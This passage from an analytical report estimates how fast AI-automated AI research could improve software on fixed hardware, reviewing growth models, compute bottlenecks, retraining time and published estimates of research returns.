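Still, a factor of 352 is 2.5 orders of magnitude, so a takeoff of four orders of magnitude would need more than one and a half inventions as important as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found one such invention in eleven years. Such an invention may also look unremarkable in a small test. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate.

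*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, illustrates how fixed hardware could hold back even a brilliant algorithm. The usual formula multiplies the quality of the algorithms, A, by the training compute, T. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider,

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T stays at 1,000 while A rises from 100 to 10,000, the usual formula gives a hundredfold gain in capability, but this one gives only a tenfold gain, and the rest requires more computation. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same history. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because computation was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for and find different improvements.

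Recent experience offers some support for that. Ho observes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. If so, progress on fixed hardware could be much faster than 9 per cent a year, but nobody has measured it.

### Four orders of magnitude at past rates

If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, an improvement of four orders of magnitude takes 4 / log₁₀ g years. If efficiency triples each year, that is 4 / 0.477, or 8.4 years. Making the same improvement in one year would require progress 8.4 times as fast, and making it in a week would require progress about 440 times as fast.

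| Gain per year | Basis | Years for four OOM | Speed-up needed for one year | Speed-up needed for one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Improvements that don't depend on scale | about 100 | about 100× | about 5,000× |
| 1.57× | Data and recipes in small models | 20 | 20× | 1,100× |
| 3× | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 8.4× | 440× |
| 6× | Combined benchmarks | 5.1 | 5.1× | 270× |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 3.3 | 3.3× | 170× |
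| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 2.2 | 2.2× | 120× |

The rows for 3 and 6 times a year are the fairest starting points for the frontier. On those figures, a one-year takeoff requires research to go five to eight times faster than it has, which would be difficult for automated researchers but not obviously impossible. A one-week takeoff requires a speed-up of several hundred times. That exceeds Forethought's rough limit of 100 times on the acceleration of AI progress, even using the most generous row.

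These estimates are measured in operations rather than hours, so they exclude any gain from faster code. The full factor of ten would cut every speed-up in the table by a quarter.

Losing the growth in computation could slow progress much more than that. Developers achieved the historical rates while their training runs and research staff were both growing rapidly. If half the orders of magnitude in the sixfold rate came from growth in computation, the rate on fixed hardware would be about 2.4 times a year. The required speed-up would then double, to about 10 times for a one-year takeoff and 540 times for a one-week takeoff.

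Ho thinks a shortage of computation would probably hold back an explosion, but doesn't rule one out. Ho gives about a 15 per cent chance that, once AI has taken over AI research, software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a single year, which is five times the pace Ho estimates now.

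## How long each round of improvement takes

Research that runs several hundred times faster than today's would still have to wait for computations to finish. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that experiments on new algorithms often take a lot of computation and that training an AI system from scratch takes months. Suppose an AI thinks of a better rule for adjusting a network's weights. It has to train small models with and without the new rule, repeat the comparison at larger sizes, and then train a successor, which can't help with research until its training ends. On fixed hardware, the experiments, the training run and the AI's own thinking also compete for the same chips.

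### Cannell's retraining bound

Cannell argued that training time limits how fast a takeoff could go. He assumed that an AI improves itself by designing a better network or learning rule and then training a new model with it, so each round takes at least as long as the training run. He combined his figures of fewer than a million top GPUs and 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP for human-level training with the assumptions that each GPU performs 1e15 FLOP per second and that each further level of capability takes ten times as much computation.

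A million such GPUs perform 1e21 FLOP per second, or 6e26 in a week. If reaching human level takes 1e26 FLOP, the next level takes 1e27, which would occupy every top GPU in the world for 11.6 days, so the AI wouldn't quite complete one level in a week. If reaching human level takes only 1e24 FLOP, the next two levels take about 3 hours and 28 hours. Cannell thought that perhaps three levels would then fit into the week, but by his own figures the third would take 11.6 days.

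These figures assume conditions that favor a hard takeoff, in which the AI controls all the GPUs, runs them at peak speed and trains across the whole planet without losing efficiency. Cannell expected distributed training to be inefficient enough to make each round 10 to 100 times longer.

But Cannell offered the bound as a limit on takeoff without software improvement, in which an AI grows by using more computation. If the AI discovers a method ten times as efficient, it can train a successor one level higher with the same number of FLOP as before, so the round takes as long as the previous one instead of ten times as long.

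The calculation looks different for a single developer with more recent hardware. Suppose a training run takes 5e26 FLOP on 200,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40 per cent. The chips perform 8e19 FLOP per second between them, so the run takes 72 days. That is close to the figure from Chan and colleagues, who write that training runs can currently take three months or more. If every round needs a run of this size, the time spent on training alone depends on how much each round gains:

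| Improvement per round | Rounds for four OOM | Time in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 14 | 2.8 years |
| 10× | 4 | 289 days |
| 100× | 2 | 145 days |

A takeoff within a year is therefore possible with full retraining if each round brings about a tenfold improvement. Full retraining is too slow for a takeoff within a week, because the 200,000 chips perform 4.8e25 FLOP in that time, about a tenth of one run. To produce even one successor in a week, the developer would need ten times as many chips or a training method that uses a tenth of the compute.

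### Rounds without a full training run

Some improvements don't require a new model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually with far less computation than the original run. A developer can also change the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Ord estimates that a loop of improving scaffolds could take seconds, while one that improves pre-training takes months and one that replaces today's chip-printing technology takes decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly. An AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may get somewhat better without changing the underlying model.

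One of Cannell's readers expected large training runs to be rare during a takeoff, with most rounds consisting of fine-tuning and combining existing parts. Cannell replied that such models can acquire new long-term knowledge only through large runs, but granted that a system that learned continually, as brains do, would have shorter cycles. His reply is now somewhat out of date. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Developers can do this with a model they have already trained, but it is unknown how many rounds one model can benefit from.

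More efficient training can also shorten each round, but efficiency used this way doesn't improve the model. A developer who doubles training efficiency can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this slows acceleration. Its central assumption is that software efficiency must double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the developer must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios most. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace of research, retraining raises the requirement to two.

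The delay is much longer if automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Forethought modelled an AI that has just completed a 100-day run and improves algorithms about ten times as fast as people do today. Half the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. In a second version, improvements take effect immediately and all the computing power goes to research. The table gives the months until capability becomes infinite in the model, which stands in for whatever real limit would come first:

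| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | First run lasts 100 days | First run lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Forethought concludes that, unless the returns to software research are very favourable, an explosion would take more than ten months if training an AI model still takes 100 days when it begins. Forethought's model leaves out large gains from fine-tuning or from running AI models more efficiently, which could shorten this time. Even in its most extreme case without retraining, the explosion takes more than a month.

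### Generation time

Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly more capable at every instant and immediately used the extra capability for research. If A is capability, a common form is

growth rate of A = k × A^p

where k is a constant and p describes how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. For example, with p = 2, k = 1 per year and a starting value of 1, A reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and infinity after exactly one year. Ord calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity, but many use such curves to describe part of a takeoff.

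Ord objects that real improvement comes in steps. He compares it to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. Such short steps hardly affect the result, but a step in AI research can last months.

In steps, the example with p = 2 becomes

A after the round = A before it + (A before it)²

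Starting from 1, this gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The numbers rise very fast, but each is finite. A finite number of rounds with a finite gain in each always produces a finite total, however steeply the gains grow.

To reach infinity by some date, an AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before it. That is possible if the generation time, the duration of one round, shrinks fast enough. In Yudkowsky's example of researchers running on ever-faster chips, it does, because each round takes half as long as the one before. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total duration grows without limit.

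Ord's theorem states that capability grows without limit in finite time if and only if two things are true:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains in capability add up to an infinite total

A becomes infinite in a finite time only if the total time for all rounds is finite and the gains to A add up without limit. Far exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because the total time for all rounds is infinite. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about 100 years, although the first million rounds add less than 15 to it.

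That last case shows how little the theorem says about danger. A hard takeoff needs four OOM, not infinity, and it can get there in a few rounds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, but a fixed minimum still allows growth that is faster than exponential, as long as the percentage gain rises from round to round. If each round in the example above takes 72 days, A passes 10,000 in the fifth round, after just under a year. The time it takes A to double falls from 72 days to less than seven, while the generation time stays the same. (The fifth round alone would have to multiply capability by 1,807, so this illustrates the mathematics and isn't a forecast.)

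Ord finds a less extreme course plausible. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, each round improves capability by the same percentage, so capability grows exponentially at machine speed until the AI nears some ceiling. If rounds settled at one week and each doubled effective compute, a gain of four orders of magnitude would take 14 weeks. That would be a hard takeoff by any ordinary standard, although growth in its main phase is only exponential.

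Ord suggests that regulators require developers to report their generation times, because capability measurements alone can't show how growth will continue. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by 10 points a month, capability would never reach infinity, although the first few months would look like the start of a curve that reaches it in a finite time.

### How many experiments fit on the machine

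Experiments are harder to count than training runs, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how large an experiment has to be to be informative. If each experiment needed one per cent of the computation of a full training run, the 200,000 chips in the earlier example could run about ten a week. If 1e19 FLOP were enough, as in Patel and Han's tests of text collections, the same chips could run nearly five million a week. Both figures assume that the chips are used for nothing else.

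Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research may improve those extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues found gains that depend on scale, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating from small experiments.

Economists describe problems like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. For AI research, let K be the computation available for experiments and L the amount of thinking, whether by people or by AI. The constant-elasticity form is

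research effort = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computation, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but when it is below 1, the shortage puts a limit on what more thinking can achieve. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no such limit.

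With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, for example, the formula reduces to 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 100, research effort rises only from 1 to 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. The table shows how much faster research goes for other values, again with equal weights and fixed computation:

| σ | 100 times more thinking | 10,000 times more thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
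| 2 | 30× | 2,550× | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6× | 15× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.3× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2× | 2× |

If σ is 0.83, the five- to eightfold speed-up needed for a one-year takeoff is possible, but the several hundredfold speed-up needed for a one-week takeoff is not. For the maximum speed-up to reach even 270 times, σ would have to be at least 0.89, and the AI would have to do a vast amount of thinking to get near that maximum.

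### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to measure σ for AI research. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. They estimated σ from how the amount of computation laboratories use per employee changes when wages change relative to the price of computation. If relative wages double and laboratories respond by using four times as much computation per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

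Computation became much cheaper relative to wages during those years, and laboratories used so much more of it per employee that Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, computation and thinking can easily substitute for each other.

They then replaced raw computation with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still devoted a growing share of their spending to computation, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

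With the table's equal weights, a hundredfold increase in thinking would make research about 35 times faster if σ is 2.58, but no faster if σ is zero. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software can improve explosively on fixed hardware only if each improvement makes the next so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could also set off an explosion. They consider that condition fairly implausible.

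The estimates still conflict without the 2024 data or with DeepMind's data alone. The paper describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating the price of computation differently lowered the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, though too close to distinguish from it.

The lower estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for the split between research and training came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every laboratory and every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although they wanted to measure the effect of that number. It also puts training computation on both sides of the equation, so it is unsurprising that the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.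 Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

There is still some reason to take the lower estimate of σ seriously. If the simpler model were correct, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This is better evidence against 2.58 than for zero.

### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

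Before that study, participants in the debate had taken their values of σ from other industries. Epoch researchers cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that, with such a value, a software explosion would end after less than one order of magnitude of improvement. In reply, Davidson reported in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from across the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up of AI research somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

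Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that he cites, the median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company rather than the typical one. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise research within days or weeks, which is fast enough to help a takeoff lasting a year but too slow to help during most of a one-week takeoff.

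Davidson also argues that AIs could use abundant thinking to get more out of a fixed set of chips. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and tune every part of the code. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. This is an intuition informed by talks with researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept that the maximum speed-up is low.

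His most important argument is that better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need. If an algorithm needs half as much computation, the laboratory can run twice as many AIs and twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Both inputs to the production function double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. On this view, a shortage of chips slows research but needn't stop it from accelerating.

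That step doesn't hold in Whitfill and Wu's second model. When efficiency doubles, the frontier model also becomes twice as good for the same computation, so an experiment near the new frontier takes as much computation as before. Davidson answers that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, since they could learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's computation. He adds that algorithms haven't improved more slowly over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computation and the world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments.

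The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because total computation and the number of researchers both grew enormously over that decade and could have made up for the loss. In a takeoff on fixed hardware, only the amount of thinking would grow. Extrapolating from smaller experiments is more promising. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage, such as learning from experiments a thousandth of the size, doesn't change whether growth is explosive in the long run. But a takeoff of four OOM could happen without long-run explosive growth. A laboratory that suddenly learned a thousand times as much from its chips might achieve most of that gain before the ceiling mattered. Better algorithms may also reduce the computation needed for thinking and for experiments at different rates, in which case whichever improved more slowly would become the bottleneck.

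Recent growth models do not settle the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes computation for experiments as an input that could weaken the feedback loop, and Tadepalli leaves the role of this computation to future research.

Davidson's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1. He calculates that the exact value within that range makes little difference until AIs supply about 100,000 times as much thinking as the human researchers did, so he expects the bottleneck to matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. Taking the bottleneck into account, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute rises by at least five OOM in less than a year without more hardware. Ho's 15 per cent for nearly the same event falls inside that range. Davidson wrote that he wasn't sure he disagreed with Epoch's overall conclusion.

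## Whether each improvement pays for the next

A software loop could stop even with enough chips. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. An AI that doubles its own efficiency can do twice as much research on the same chips, but if the next doubling takes three times as much work, progress still slows.

An older argument against a hard takeoff generalizes this into a rule that each doubling of resources adds roughly the same amount of capability. Chess programs, for example, gain about the same number of rating points whenever their computing power doubles. A programmer can write a noticeably better program in two years than in one, but adding a single day to a year makes no noticeable difference. On this view, the rule still holds when a technology is used to improve itself. For decades, engineers have used each generation of computers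 to design the next, but each generation takes about twice as much computing power to design as the last, and growth has been steady rather than explosive.

One objection is that a better algorithm can help far more than doubling the hardware a few times. In 1977 the inventors of a code challenged people to factor a 129-digit number. Early estimates of the time needed ran to quadrillions of years, but volunteers factored it in 1994, mainly because mathematicians had found much better methods.

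The argument also depends heavily on the word "twice". If the next design takes twice the work and the new machines work twice as fast, it takes as long as the last one. At 1.9 times the work, each design takes less time than the one before, and at 2.1 times it takes more. A rule of thumb drawn from chess and programming is much too rough to distinguish these cases.

### Deriving the threshold

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the one before. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling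 takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The endless series of doublings then takes eight months in total, so efficiency in this toy model becomes infinite at that point.

Economists express the same competition in the semi-endogenous growth equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

increase in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology, here software. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research.
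- R is research effort, whether by people or by AI.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × R^λ / A^β. If R stays constant, this falls as A rises, so a fixed human staff makes slower and slower percentage gains. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R is proportional to A, and

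growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

This rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Economists can estimate r before any automation, because steady growth requires R^λ and A^β to rise equally fast. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times software doubles each time effort doubles.

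Each time software doubles, the time to the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). If λ is 1, this factor is 1.35 for r = 0.7 and 0.85 for r = 1.3. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes 30 days:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 40 days | 30 days | 26 days |
| 3rd | 54 days | 30 days | 22 days |
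| 4th | 73 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| 5th | 98 days | 30 days | 16 days |
| 13th | 1,060 days | 30 days | 4.4 days |
| Total for four OOM | 12 years | 13 months | 6 months |

With r = 1.3, the doubling times add up to 203 days, so software would become infinitely good 24 days after improving by four orders of magnitude. In reality, r has to fall below 1 before then. The acceleration is also weaker if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.3 instead of 1, each doubling takes 95 per cent as long as the last, and improving by four orders of magnitude takes ten months.

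The sharp divide at r = 1 comes partly from the form of the equation. Ord points out that other equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. If A grew at a rate of A × log A per year, starting from 2, it would reach 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. A would always remain finite, but that would make little difference to people living through the third year.

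### A faster start and a self-sustaining loop

The 30-day first doubling is a generous assumption. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months. They suggest that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because AIs would do much more thinking than people do.

That speed-up happens once, when the AIs take over the research, and doesn't require r to be above 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. If human-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If the workforce grew 10,000-fold and λ were 0.3, research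 would go about 16 times faster.

A large enough jump could produce a hard takeoff even if progress then slowed. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one day, software would improve by four orders of magnitude in 147 days, although each doubling would take longer than the one before. The same improvement would take three years with r = 1.3 and a first doubling of six months, which is today's pace.

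In this model, a takeoff much shorter than a year requires a large one-off speed-up whatever the value of r, unless doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If ideas never got harder to find, r would be infinite, and with λ = 1 each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's example. If the first doubling took six months, all the doublings together would still take 12 months. For a one-week takeoff, the first doubling would have to be about 50 times faster than today's.

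Even a loop that slows down could be disruptive. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. They say this is very roughly comparable to the current yearly growth of AI capacity from software and hardware combined, but it would start from AIs that can already do all AI research.

### Evidence from past research

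To estimate r, researchers compare how fast algorithms have improved in a field with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. The published estimates differ widely:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under many simple constraints) | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | 1.3–1.4 | 0.7–2.4 |
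| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solving large sets of logical conditions | 3.5 | not given |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | not given |

Eth and Davidson calculated the last figure themselves. Across many kinds of algorithms, the median improvement on large problems was 28 per cent a year, while employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees each grew by about 7 per cent. They advise taking the result "with an especially large grain of salt". Improvement also varied widely, and close to half of the kinds of algorithms hardly improved.

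Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of their ranges include values below it. The exception is Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models, which is also the most relevant. But it measures the computation needed to train a model, and the size of an AI workforce depends on the computation needed to run one. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research is equally productive at reducing both.

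They add that hardware grew throughout the period these estimates cover, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. In that case, the estimates of r would be too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and fine-tuning, and this omission would make them too low. Using author lists from published papers to count researchers could bias the estimates either way.

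Eth and Davidson's best guess was 1 to 4 once they allowed for such later improvements and for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. They reduced it to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. This range is more relevant here, and it leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

How fast progress would accelerate also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, using averages from Ho and Whitfill of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. These values give r = 1.39, but they also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

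### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In August 2025, Forethought published a simulation by Davidson and Houlden of what happens after AI takes over all AI research. In their scenario, 30 AIs replace each human researcher at a company, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. The computing power stays fixed. The simulation draws four uncertain numbers at random, runs the growth equation and repeats this many times:

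| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ, reduced because experiments don't grow | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mostly on informal evidence. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times. Their typical answer was 5, which implies 10 for software if software accounts for half of progress. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the implied figure for software rose to 28. A simple formula gave 15, by multiplying a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers by a factor of 5.5 from having them think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious.

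Their median r of 1.2 also depends a good deal on judgement. They began with 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it, because more efficient training makes AIs more capable as well as more numerous. They raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the gains that people would use up before automation. If they had first multiplied by 1.5 instead of 2, the same steps would give about 0.9, and the median run would slow down instead of speeding up.

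Davidson and Houlden report these results:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to 60 and 20 per cent and warn against trusting even that much precision. A year of recent progress means roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute, from hardware and software together, so four orders of magnitude is about four years of progress. The chance of gaining that much in one year lies between the two figures in the first column.

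Feedback has little net effect on the one-year results. To fit three years of progress into one through software alone, software has to improve six times as fast as it does now. To fit in ten years of progress, it has to improve 20 times as fast. The inputs give a 60 per cent chance that the initial speed-up is at least 6 and a 17 per cent chance that it is at least 20. So if software kept its initial pace for a year, with no feedback and no ceiling, the results would be almost the same as in the simulation, where the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or reach the ceiling.

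The four-month results depend much more on feedback. Making three years of progress in four months requires an 18-fold speed-up, and the inputs give only a 21 per cent chance of one that large at the start. Ten years of progress requires a 60-fold speed-up, which the inputs rule out at the start. The simulation still gives a 41 per cent chance of three years of progress and a 12 per cent chance of ten, because progress keeps accelerating in some runs.

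In each run, r falls by a fixed amount every time software doubles, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last. With a ceiling 11 OOM away, progress would begin to slow after 1.8 OOM, when it would be at most a third faster than just after the initial jump. If r starts at 2.4 instead, progress speeds up for the first 6.4 OOM. Davidson and Houlden chose this rule for simplicity and say it could be very wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse early or hold up until close to the ceiling.

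They also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of three years' progress in one barely changed, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32 per cent. They attribute the rise to the higher starting r and more distant ceiling, which they used because this version begins before the early gains are gone.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

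All these models combine the number of AI researchers and their ability in a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that enough weak researchers would then be equivalent to any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore divides AI progress into two parts:

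- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

Suppose L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour, measured in researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Total research effort can't exceed either of these limits:

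- L + X
- L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half of all tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the rest. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is 366-fold.

Greater efficiency alone is therefore not enough, because the remaining human tasks slow overall progress. Nor is greater capability alone, since an AI that learns to do more tasks on the same chips adds no labour and has to spread the same computing power more thinly. For progress to keep accelerating, both limits must rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, so each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

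Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year, while the number of staff at the leading laboratories has doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, meaning that efficiency doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

For capability, Tadepalli needed to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which nobody measures directly. METR publishes a time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Tadepalli then estimates how much work lies in tasks of each length. In METR's collection of tasks, each doubling of the horizon brings about 60 per cent of the remaining work within reach. Combining these figures gives capability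 returns of 3.45, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges in 200,000 random draws:

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

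Efficiency was lower than capability in 80 per cent of draws. Capability alone improved fast enough in 37 per cent of draws, and efficiency alone did in 7 per cent. Uncertainty about efficiency progress matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

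Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is the share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. Both estimates are fragile. The capability estimate relies on 96 timed tasks, of which only 15 took people more than four hours and none took more than 18.5, although research projects often last months. The median across the draws was 2.01, well below the best estimate. The efficiency estimate relies on published rates of progress that differ by about a factor of ten, and a reduction of about 6 per cent would bring it down to the threshold of 1.

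An explosion in Tadepalli's sense also needn't be fast. With returns of 1.07 and λ of 1, each doubling takes about 96 per cent as long as the last. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency now doubles about every nine months. Starting from that pace, an improvement of four orders of magnitude would take 7.7 years, compared with ten years without acceleration. The 49 per cent therefore includes many draws that are far too slow to count as a hard takeoff.

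The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the power they need for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely.
- It counts superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as higher efficiency on that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by better judgement.
- It never lets AI do every task, so it says nothing about what happens after full automation, which is where the models of Eth, Davidson and Houlden begin.
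- It combines rates measured over different periods, during which computing power was growing.

### What laboratories have seen so far

AI already does much of the work at the leading laboratories. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Yet Anthropic has not seen a sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

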